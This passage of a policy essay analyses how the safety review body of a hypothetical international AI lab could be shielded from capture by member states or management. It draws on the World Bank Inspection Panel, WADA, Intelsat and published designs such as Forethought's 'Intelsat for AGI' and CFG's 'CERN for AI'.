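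People will try to manipulate any count that affects the panel's reputation. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this to happen to their own measures as soon as those measures matter, and would have the supervisor keep the raw logs, check a sample of decisions and publish any change to the counting rules. For example, management might inflate the number of decisions that change after a challenge by asking for 90 days of internet access for a model that needs 30, then accepting 30 when a reviewer objects. The record would show a successful challenge, although management had got what it wanted. An auditor could catch this by comparing the request with the project plan the engineers wrote before the review began.

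## Does protection from one side expose the body to the other?

Many safeguards against management move a power to the member states. If the council pays the safety authority, the director cannot cut its budget, but a government can threaten to. If the reviewers are the director's employees, no government can dismiss them, but the director can. A safety authority that answered to nobody would avoid both problems, but nobody could remove reviewers who were incompetent or had fallen behind the science, and people harmed by a bad decision would have nowhere to complain.

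Some powers need not go to either side. If the charter fixes the reviewers' pay, for instance, neither the director nor a government controls it. But someone has to choose the reviewers, and whoever does so gains influence over them.

### Four, five or six votes

The voting rule in any charter involves a trade-off. On a panel of seven where approval takes m votes, an interested party needs m captured seats to force through a run that all seven reviewers would honestly refuse, and 8 − m to block a run that all seven would honestly approve. The two numbers add up to eight, so raising m makes it harder to force a run through but easier to block one, and lowering m does the reverse.

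The last two columns of this table assume that each member of the invented lab names one reviewer.

| Votes needed to approve | Seats needed to force an unsafe approval | Seats needed to block a safe run | Smallest voting share that could force approval | Smallest voting share that could block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Five | 5 | 3 | 40% | 15% |
| Six | 6 | 2 | 60% | 10% |

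To compare the rules, suppose that each reviewer independently has a one in ten chance of being under orders to vote the wrong way, and that everyone else votes correctly. If approval takes four votes, the panel will block 0.3 per cent of safe runs and approve 0.3 per cent of unsafe ones. If it takes five, the panel will block 2.6 per cent of safe runs and approve 0.02 per cent of unsafe ones. If it takes six, the panel will block 15 per cent of safe runs and approve fewer than one unsafe run in 100,000.

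If safe and unsafe runs are equally common, raising the approval requirement from four votes to five is worthwhile when a wrong approval is more than nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, but raising it from five to six is worthwhile only when a wrong approval is more than 729 times as bad. People who think a wrong approval could kill everyone may well accept the additional wrong refusals, but they should expect governments to use the extra blocking power.

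This calculation fits governments that each instruct their own reviewer, but it fits management badly because a director can mislead all seven reviewers with one summary, however many votes approval requires. Adding seats eases the trade-off between the two abuses. With eleven reviewers and eight votes needed to approve, a party would need eight seats to force an approval and four to block one, compared with five and three on the present panel. But the lab would have to find four more qualified people in a field where few exist.

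### The Inspection Panel's first years

The World Bank's Inspection Panel has three members, who investigate complaints from people who say that a Bank project harmed them because the Bank broke its own rules. The panel reports to the board of executive directors, which represents the Bank's member countries, so that management cannot control it. In the 1990s it had trouble with both management and the member governments.

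According to the World Bank Inspection Panel's official history, an outside review in 1992 found serious failures in a dam project the Bank had financed on India's Narmada River. An internal task force described an "approval culture" that rewarded staff for pushing through as many projects as possible. A US congressional committee then threatened to cut off funding unless the Bank accepted some form of accountability. The board created the panel in September 1993, but at one director's suggestion it left the word "independent" out of the title.

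The panel could not stop a loan, and it needed the board's permission to begin a full investigation. It got that permission for its first case, a proposed dam in Nepal, although management insisted it had followed every relevant policy. The panel found many problems, and after a separate review of the project's economics, the Bank's new president withdrew the Bank's support in August 1995. The board approved only one more full investigation in the next five years. Of the first 15 complaints, two led to investigations, and the board rejected the panel's recommendation to investigate four others.

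Bradlow's *Lessons from the NGO Campaign Against the Second Review* explains how the Bank's management escaped scrutiny by the panel that was supposed to examine its conduct. When a complaint arrived, management denied responsibility for the harm and negotiated a plan with the borrowing government to fix the problems, without consulting the people who had complained. It often discussed the case with board members before the panel had reported. By the time the directors voted, the only question left seemed to be what the borrower had done wrong. Directors from borrowing countries objected that the panel's job was to investigate the Bank, not governments, and usually opposed an investigation.

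Borrowing governments and management had different reasons for avoiding an inquiry, but their efforts reinforced each other, as Laffont and Tirole predicted would happen when two interests both benefit from silence. The same could happen at a joint lab if the director proposed a quick repair to A's model and A then told the council that a full review was no longer needed.

### What changed in 1999

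The board asked six directors, three from borrowing countries and three from countries that supply capital, to propose a solution. Their confidential draft leaked in early 1999, and campaigners thought it would make the panel useless. The draft would have let management submit its repair plan before any investigation. It would also have required the board to accept the panel's recommendations without discussion, except on "technical criteria". The draft did not define that term, so any director could have treated an objection as technical.

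After two meetings with critics, the board adopted a better version. It limited the technical criteria to facts that anyone could check, such as whether at least two affected people had complained and whether they had already raised the matter with management. Management could submit a repair plan only after the panel had investigated. In return, the panel had to confine its preliminary review to whether a complaint was eligible. The board also kept a standard that campaigners disliked, under which the panel compares people's situation with what it would have been without the project, rather than if the Bank had followed its rules.

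Over the next decade, the board approved all 20 of the panel's recommendations to investigate. One early case concerned a plan to resettle people in a Tibetan area of China. China objected because a campaign group based in the United States had filed the complaint. The board avoided ruling on the objection by ordering the investigation itself, and China eventually went ahead with the plan without the Bank's money.

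These reforms are good evidence that protecting a body from one side need not expose it to the other. The board gave up most of its freedom to refuse an inquiry and management lost its chance to pre-empt one, but neither gained the power the other lost. The evidence is limited, because Bradlow took part in the campaign and the figures come from the panel's own history. The figures count investigations and do not measure how often the Bank repaired the harm. The panel may also have learned to recommend only cases that the board would accept.

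### When the board agrees with management

A 2026 dispute at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, was less encouraging. The IFC has its own watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which also reports to the board. ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) describes the CAO's investigation of six IFC-supported Cambodian lenders after borrowers complained of predatory lending. In 2023 IFC management tried to stop the inquiry, arguing that it fell outside the CAO's mandate, then withdrew the objection. The CAO's final report concluded that the IFC had failed to follow its environmental and social policies and that borrowers had suffered as a result.

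Management replied that those policies did not apply to microfinance. The board agreed. In a statement on 24 June, the IFC (2026) said that the board's view was that "there has been no policy noncompliance" and that the board had approved a plan to help the 18 people who had complained. The CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned the next day. In July the board told the CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and take no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy, according to the CAO (2026).

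The board may have read its own policies correctly, and it had the watchdog's report published beside management's reply, so outsiders can compare them. The July order is more worrying because it halted cases that were still undecided. The equivalent in a lab would be a council losing patience with the safety panel and telling it to stop reviewing models for internal use. Advocates for affected communities complain of a similar restriction in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026). They say the board approved a dam in Bhutan financed by both the Bank and the IFC, but denied affected communities access to the CAO.

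The CAO was formally independent of management throughout, but this did not protect its finding once the board sided with management. The Inspection Panel reported to the board both before and after 1999, with very different results. An outsider can therefore learn little about a body's independence in practice from the fact that it reports to the board. Better evidence is how often the board has accepted unwelcome findings and whether it can narrow the body's remit while a case is open. In a lab, a rule that any loosening applies only to later training runs would also stop the council from narrowing the remit during a review.

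The Inspection Panel will soon disappear in a merger of the World Bank's accountability bodies, which the Bank announced in June 2026 (World Bank, 2026). The merged body will report to the boards under a single director general. Bradlow and another law professor, David Hunter, had argued in *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (Inter Press Service, 2026) against putting one person in charge of compliance reviews. They thought three members with staggered six-year terms would resist pressure better.

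A three-member panel is probably harder to capture than a single head, though the advantage is less clear than it looks. The Inspection Panel's founding members decided to work by consensus, so one captured member could have blocked a finding, just as one captured director general can. But that member would have had to argue with two colleagues who had read the same evidence, while a director general can drop a case without convincing a colleague.

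### The World Anti-Doping Agency

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules on drugs in sport, is exposed to two sides by design. Governments and the Olympic movement share its costs equally and originally split its board between them. In principle, sports officials can resist a government that protects its athletes, and governments can do the same when a federation protects its stars. But both sides want successful Games, so both may be reluctant to pursue a scandal.

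A working group formed after the Russian doping scandal recommended more independence at the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), according to Cyclingnews' *WADA approves governance reforms*. By 2021 the agency had settled on an executive committee of 16, which Infobae's *WADA approves governance reforms amid criticism from athlete groups* (2021) lists as five members from sport, five from governments, five independents and the chair of the athletes' council. If everyone votes and each group votes together, any two of the groups of five form a majority. The independents can therefore settle a dispute between governments and sports bodies, but they cannot block a measure that both support.

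Several athletes' groups called the 2021 changes little more than cosmetic, as WTOP's *WADA approves reforms, athlete groups say they're not enough* (2021) reports. A further round of changes enlarged the main board from 38 members to 42, adding two seats for athletes and two for national anti-doping agencies, according to Sport Resolutions' *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations*. With two votes in 42, athletes can make the board hear an objection, but they will seldom change the result.

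The reforms did not prevent a long dispute with the United States. Before the 2021 Tokyo Olympics, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned drug. China's anti-doping agency blamed contaminated food, and WADA did not appeal. The case became public in 2024, and the United States has withheld its dues ever since, under Presidents Biden and Trump. Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) puts the unpaid dues at $11.4 million over three years and says the United States also objects to WADA's earlier response to Russian doping.

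The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so WADA could lose two dollars for every dollar a government withholds. The US dues for 2026 were about $4 million, nearly 8 per cent of that year's budget, and the loss could reach 15 per cent if the matching money also disappeared. WADA has already cut research funding and left jobs vacant. Its risk committee now considers money the agency's biggest risk, according to Carveth's *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (2026).

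American officials would call this accountability. If WADA let Chinese swimmers off too easily, withholding money may be one of the few ways to make it respond. But a government could also withhold money to punish an agency for an honest decision, and the cuts would damage testing and research just as much. A joint lab that split its costs between governments and private backers should not copy the matching rule, which doubles the pressure any one government can apply. It could instead suspend the votes of members that fall behind on payments, though a large member might then leave.

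In November 2026 WADA's board approved limits on the host country's role in planning tests and choosing which athletes to test at future Olympics. *WADA Discusses Need for Independent Testing at Major Events* (Frodyma, 2026) reports that the US anti-doping agency had already disagreed with WADA's push for independent testing. The next Summer Games are in Los Angeles in 2028, so an American official might suspect retaliation. The rule is still sensible because it applies to every host, and every host has an interest in its own athletes' results. A lab could likewise stop the country that hosts the data centre from choosing the tests for that country's own projects.

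### Dividing powers without multiplying them

The best-known remedy is to give appointment, pay and dismissal to different parties. The World Bank (2020) did this only partly when it updated the Inspection Panel's rules. The Bank's president nominated members after consulting the directors, who then appointed them. Only the directors could dismiss a member, and only for cause. The directors set full-time members' pay on the president's recommendation. Management could therefore still keep someone it expected to be awkward off the panel by declining to nominate them.

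Dividing powers over reviewers among several parties can make capture more likely if any one power is enough to sway a reviewer. Suppose that each party holding such a power has a 20 per cent chance of abusing it. If one party holds all three powers, the chance of abuse is 20 per cent. If three independent parties hold one each, the chance that at least one of them abuses it is 49 per cent. The risk of capture falls to 0.8 per cent only if swaying a reviewer requires all three powers together.

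The founders therefore have to weaken each power as well as divide it. An outside scientific academy could draw up a shortlist from which the council must choose, so neither the academy nor the council could install a friend alone. Advance payments would protect the budget. The charter could list the grounds for dismissal and leave an outside judge to decide whether they applied. This last rule also addresses the objection to a body that nobody controls, because the judge could still remove an incompetent or dishonest reviewer.

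A long single term protects a reviewer from both sides, since neither can offer her reappointment. The Inspection Panel's members served a single five-year term under the 2020 rules, and the head of the merged body will also serve one, according to the CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026). WADA lengthened its president's first term from three years to six, but this protects the president only partly, because one who wants a second term must still keep voters happy.

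If the invented lab gave its reviewers seven-year terms and replaced one each year, a new majority on the council would need three years to fill enough seats to block a run and five to approve one. But the reviewers' knowledge would go out of date quickly. A reviewer appointed in early 2020 would have started before ChatGPT existed and would still be voting in 2026. The lab could require reviewers to spend time each year working with the tests, though not on projects they will review.

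Rules about later jobs protect less evenly against the two sides. The World Bank bars panel members from working for the Bank after their term, which removes the most obvious reward management could offer, but a national ministry can still hire them. If a lab copied this rule, a civil servant who expected to return to her own government would still have a reason to please it. Her government's offer might even matter more to her because she couldn't work for the lab.

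### A group that neither side controls

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a different remedy in *Tripartism*, first published in 1991. They started from the problem that repeated dealings and some discretion help regulators and companies learn to cooperate, but also encourage capture. The usual ways to prevent capture are to rotate staff, limit their discretion or make one agency responsible for several industries, but these also make cooperation harder.

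Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a public interest group. In the full version of the proposal, the group sees all the information that the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue the company. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator, while the regulator could keep experienced staff who know the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite also concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. For example, an inspector who overlooks a trivial fault may get more help with a serious one.

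Critics doubted that the group would stay true to its purpose. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite gave too little weight to the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so their proposals were unlikely to serve the general welfare. *Empowering Stakeholders* calls collaborative regulation useful but limited, partly because its intended beneficiaries must be able to keep fringe groups from subverting the process. Both objections would apply to an AI lab. One group might oppose all advanced AI and object to every run, while another might depend on donations from B's national AI company.

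The Inspection Panel's experience supports giving outsiders standing. Affected people have filed 186 complaints without needing permission from management or their government. Outsiders also saved the 1999 reforms. But the campaigners worked partly through the US Treasury and Congress, and Bradlow worried about how much power rich countries, especially the United States, had over a bank whose policies barely affected their own citizens. An outside group may win its argument by increasing the power of the strongest member state.

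An AI lab would also need someone to represent the people a dangerous model would harm, because most of them are unaware of the risk and cannot yet point to an injury. The charter could give this role to a group of scientists and public representatives from non-member countries, with access to the safety case and the reviewers' written opinions. Several organisations could compete for the role every few years so that members could replace one that had lost its independence, provided that neither the director nor any single government could decide the result.

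The group should have a right of appeal rather than a veto. It might have one appeal per project, with an outside panel of experts required to decide within ten days. If it could appeal only against approvals, B could encourage a friendly group to delay C's project. If it could also appeal against refusals, C's researchers could ask it to appeal when B obstructed them, and that benefit would justify a delay of up to ten days.

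The marks in this table are judgements based on how similar rules have worked elsewhere, because nobody has tried these rules together in an AI lab.

| Safeguard | State obstruction | State shielding | Management influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers answer to the council instead of the director | Harms | Harms | Helps |
| Reviewers answer to the director instead of the council | Helps | Helps, unless the director needs that government's money | Harms |
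| Approval takes six votes out of seven instead of five | Harms | Helps | Helps, but does nothing if one summary misleads everyone |
| The panel has eleven seats, and approval takes eight votes | Helps | Helps | Helps, but does nothing if one summary misleads everyone |
| A substitute votes for a reviewer whose government has a stake in the project | Helps | Helps | Does nothing |
| Members pay the safety authority several years in advance | Helps | Helps | Helps, if the director cannot redirect the money |
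| Reviewers serve one long term, and one seat changes each year | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Reviewers may not work for the lab afterwards | Does nothing | Does nothing | Helps |
| Reviewers can open test records without asking | Does nothing | Helps | Helps |
| The charter sets a minimum review period | Harms slightly, by delaying every project | Helps | Helps |
| The charter sets a deadline for each review | Helps | Harms, if the deadline is short | Harms, if the deadline is short |
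| Staff can file formal dissents | Harms, if each one pauses the work | Helps | Helps |
| An outside group can appeal against approvals and refusals | Helps | Helps | Helps |

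## How do published designs for an international AI lab fare against each route?

Several published designs combine safeguards like these, either for a whole lab or for the body that would check one. For each design, we can ask who could stop a training run, who appoints and dismisses those people, where they get their information, and what one government or the director could do alone.

An early paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a ban on everyone else. More detailed plans have since superseded it, but the idea of a monopoly remains. A monopoly makes the safety authority more valuable to capture, because whoever controls it also decides whether anyone gets more advanced AI.

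### Votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It models the project on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The project's founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

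Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and other shareholders would have no vote. The US would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves another 10 per cent for countries that agree not to train their own frontier models. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could pass or block them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the design's core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions and letting the US make the rest day to day. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Any four founders could block a major decision, however few shares they held. The US could also block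 one alone, since everyone else together has only 48 per cent of the votes.

The draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the votes. Without that test, the eight smaller founders cannot block a decision with their 15 per cent of the votes. The US can seek support from non-founding members instead, and the plan encourages China to become one. If China bought all 23 percentage points on sale, it and the US could pass a major decision against the wishes of all eight.

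The US might not need a partner at all. The draft does not settle whether the reserved shares carry votes, or whether shares without votes count towards the total. If only usable votes count, the result depends on who has joined:

| Who votes besides the nine founders | Total votes | US share of them | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 67 | 78% | None |
| Countries with the reserved 10 points | 77 | 68% | None |
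| Countries that have bought all 23 points on sale | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| Both groups | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

On this reading, the US starts with two thirds of the votes and keeps that share until the total passes 78. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so the US could amend it alone in the early years. This is probably an oversight, because Forethought wants the most important decisions to constrain the US. Putting the founders' test into the treaty would correct it.

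### Is a training run a major decision?

The main proposal lists three kinds of major decision: what values and limits to build into the models, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers it learns in training). The appendix adds others, such as which company to hire. Neither list includes starting or stopping a training run.

The lists are only examples, so the founders could add training runs to them. The lab would also follow a responsible scaling policy, as Anthropic does, and the policy would need two thirds of the votes to be approved. But the draft does not create a safety authority to decide whether a particular run satisfies the policy. By default, that decision would require only a simple majority, which the US would hold by itself.

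The US could therefore approve a doubtful run of its own and stop a sound one that another member wanted. Outside the lab, members would need permission to train any model that takes more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and granting permission isn't on the list of major decisions either. The US could refuse a German project and allow an American one, and Germany would have no independent body to ask whether the two cases differed. If "deploy" covers only release to outsiders, a US majority could also let researchers use a risky model inside the lab.

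Encryption would offer some protection. If this is technically feasible, the founders would each hold part of every model's encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan with fuller notes, suggests Shamir's secret sharing. In this method, the key is the value at zero of a random degree-five polynomial, and each founder receives one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key, while five are compatible with every possible key. Four founders could then stop the US from using a finished model. They could not stop a training run this way, because the computers need the weights throughout.

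### Who holds the kill switch?

In Forethought's design, the lab's data centres would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". It is unclear whether one leader could use them alone or all nine would have to act together. If one leader is enough, New Zealand's prime minister could halt the entire lab for any reason. If all nine are needed, the US could block the use of the switches, even though they are meant to stop it from seizing the project. The draft treaty does not mention kill switches.

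A threshold between one and nine founders would work better. If any three founders could halt a run, no single government could obstruct it, and the US could not protect a run that three allies thought dangerous. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) mentions a similar device, in which a set number of parties in a larger group could remotely disable critical hardware.

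A remote switch also wouldn't work if the data centres were cut off from outside networks, as Hastings-Woodhouse wants for security. In that design, an order to stop has to go through a designated person inside the project. Half of the Intelsat plan's computing power would be on US territory, so if those sites were cut off in the same way, a foreign leader's order to stop them would depend on someone in the US carrying it out.

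Forethought accepts that the US might refuse the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. This might deter a seizure of the project, but it would be a poor safety veto, because a founder would be very unlikely to destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware over an ambiguous test result. A safety authority more often needs a switch that pauses a run for a day without damaging the chips.

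### The company that does the work

The lab would hire one or more companies to develop its models (Forethought's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Management's influence would then come mainly from the contractor, whose staff would run the training and know the most about the results. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the member states would have formal authority over the contractor but might have little real authority.

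Choosing a company is a major decision, so replacing one presumably is too. The US could therefore keep a contractor that every other member distrusted. The contractor could also own shares in the lab, in which case it would profit as both investor and supplier if a model came out early.

The members could limit this with a contract that requires the company to hand over the original test records and let outside reviewers run their own tests, and that ties none of its payment to a launch date. They could also pay a second company to look for faults in the first one's safety case. The second company would have the expertise and a strong reason to find faults, but it might exaggerate them to win the next contract.

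The original Intelsat relied on a contractor as well. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how COMSAT, a private company set up by the US government, managed the system for its first 15 years and bought the technology from other firms. The US began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 points from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so with their support the US could then pass these decisions over European opposition.

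An expiring veto of this kind is a good defence against a government that wants to hold back a rival, but a safety objection should not lapse just because 60 days have passed. A lab could let vetoes expire for budgets and contracts but not for training runs.

Intelsat's smaller members got better terms in 1973, when new agreements capped the US at 40 per cent of the votes, but by then the network had covered the whole world for about four years. Forethought's treaty also postpones the permanent arrangements, until 2045 or five years after the lab develops AGI, whichever comes first. Smaller members might gain more influence only after the lab has made its most dangerous decisions.

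### A member board and two expert boards

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, starts instead from the worry that Europe will depend on other countries for AI. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, describes a lab for EU countries and close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. CFG expects the lab to cost €30–35 billion in the first three years.

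A board of government representatives would appoint the executive director and could replace her. It would also approve significant decisions about scaling up models. Two boards of independent experts would report to it. The Mission Alignment Board would conduct internal audits, and the Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger models and releases, help write the safety rules and check whether the lab followed them.

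CFG is unclear about whether these experts could stop anything. In one passage, the governments approve scaling decisions that the Scaling and Deployment Board has proposed, so the experts could block a run by not proposing it. In another, the experts only make recommendations. The second reading is more likely, because CFG leaves "ultimate control" with the member countries.

CFG defends political control by arguing that an apparently neutral board would invite "backdoor influence". This is a serious argument because a government that openly votes for a risky run is at least responsible for its vote and has no need to capture a panel of experts. But the argument holds only if every member sees the experts' original advice before voting.

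How much one state could do alone depends on voting weights and thresholds, which CFG leaves to later negotiation. The other members would have to approve each country's representative by a supermajority, so they could reject a known obstructionist, but also someone who asked a lot of questions. Strategic decisions might need both a supermajority of all members and a supermajority of the founders. CFG would also let members suspend or expel a country for "deliberate obstruction" of the lab's mission. That could deter a government from blocking a rival's project, but a majority that wanted to move quickly could use the same rule against the one government that sincerely thought a training run was unsafe. A lab that adopted the rule should let an outside panel decide whether an objection was sincere.

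The plan partly protects against capture by management. The Scaling and Deployment Board is outside the executive director's authority, and the governments appoint its members at staggered intervals. But the board shares responsibility for enforcing the safety rules with a director of security, whom the executive director appoints and can dismiss. The governments would stay out of daily operations and receive reports from the lab's leaders every three months. A ten-week training run could start and finish between two reports, and if something went wrong in the fifth week, the executive director would probably decide whether to halt it.

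### Taking a national safety board abroad

Hastings-Woodhouse designs a project for one government but gives its safety board more power than either international plan does. The board's decisions at checkpoints are binding, and it has the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. She contrasts it with the panel of four physicists who advised on nuclear weapons in 1945. The physicists were not full members of the committee they advised, and the committee did not have to follow their recommendations. CFG's Scaling and Deployment Board looks more like that panel than like her board.

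She suggests copying the appointment process of the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members, no more than three from the same political party, and the Senate confirms them. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

A lab run by several states would have to replace nearly all of this. An outside academy could still draw up the shortlist, but the limit on parties would have to become a limit on nationality, which would be easier to evade. Under a rule of one reviewer per country, three close allies could still appoint three like-minded reviewers, and with five seats and a two-thirds rule, two votes are enough to block a run.

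Whoever defines expertise could also quietly influence the board. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas saw the risks differently. A government that wanted a lenient board could argue for judging expertise by general publication records in machine learning, while one that wanted to obstruct the lab could insist on a background in safety research. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers specific knowledge of catastrophic risks, which is reasonable for this job, but the charter should define expertise in advance.

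She limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others. This limit would be even more useful in an international lab, because a reviewer could not openly object that a run would help a commercial rival. She concedes that safety and strategy are hard to separate, since fear of falling behind can affect how much risk people accept without their noticing.

The president's power to halt training without anyone else's approval is the hardest part to adapt. If each of seven heads of government had it, each could hold up a rival's project indefinitely. If the council had to vote first, an emergency might be over before it met. The lab could let each government order one three-day halt a year, in its own name, and require a vote for anything longer. If all seven used their halts one after another, training would stop for 21 days.

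### A supervisor with pooled funding

Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom have a disclosed interest in the idea, propose a supervisor that would take an objection first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. In a lab that governments own, the board step would take the objection to those governments. If the objection concerned a project that A was shielding, A would hear of it before any outsider did. The supervisor should be able to skip the board when a member state is involved.

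The independent body would also administer the pooled fund that pays supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that no contributor should supply more than 20 per cent of its money, and that it should have two years of funding before it begins. If the same cap applied to the invented lab's safety authority, which costs €50 million a year, Member A would pay €10 million instead of €20 million, so withholding its share would remove only half as much money. The five smallest members would have to raise their combined payment from €20 million to €30 million, and some might refuse.

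Members of the independent body would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of their colleagues could remove them. This would protect them from companies and governments, but it would also keep them in office if they went wrong as a group. Only this body could extend an emergency stop, but it would not inspect models or certify their safety. Unless it had its own technical staff, it would have to rely on information from the supervisor who had ordered the stop and the lab that wanted it lifted.

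### Would a joint lab buy time?

The best argument for a joint lab is that it could end the race. Companies that want to slow down fear that others will overtake them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a single project would let them spend more on safety without falling behind. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. A monopoly would also remove the main reason members might all demand faster approvals at the same time.

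But a lead only gives the lab the opportunity to be careful, and someone has to decide to use it. Under Forethought's plan, the US would decide, unless the treaty made training runs a major decision. The lab would also start by speeding up, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead to slow down later. A member that paid for the faster work would have no guarantee that the lab would later slow down.

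Forethought lists other drawbacks, including bureaucracy, weaker security with more countries involved, and a dangerous concentration of power compared with well-regulated companies. The plan's author has since become more hesitant about the idea, and Forethought does not expect to continue the work.

Bostrom would leave development with companies and let people and governments around the world buy their shares. He argues that this is more practical, since international organisations are often slow and may be unable to run a competitive AGI project. Foreign shareholders would get votes and profits, but the host government would keep the power to block a model or halt development. A single state could therefore still obstruct or shield a project, and managers would have a stronger profit motive than in a public lab.

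Other critics think a joint lab would distract governments from treaties and verification. They expect that any lab governments might realistically build would be a new competitor some way behind the leading companies and would do little for safety. They think merging the leading companies during a pause would help far more but is unrealistic. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, then create an agency to inspect compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also proposes halting dangerous development first. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, that proposal's conditions for ending the halt include a cautious, globally monitored development project.

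That order would give governments another way to obstruct. If the halt could end only when a particular state joined the project, that state could keep everyone else's limits in force by staying out. Governments might also be reluctant to create a lab that could become more powerful than any one of them.

The distraction argument is strongest against a lab like CFG's, which would have rivals and no power to slow them down. It is weaker against Forethought's plan, because a monopoly already requires a treaty, a limit on outside training and inspectors to enforce that limit. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) combines a monitoring agency with a joint lab. The agency would let countries accumulate large amounts of computing power only if they committed to safe practices that it could verify, and it would supervise how the lab shared its models.

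The lab's safety authority could also turn to such an agency when both the director and the council wanted it to give way. If the lab's seven members also controlled the agency, they could put the same pressure on it as on the safety authority. The agency would be a better check if countries outside the lab held enough of its votes to continue an inspection the members opposed.
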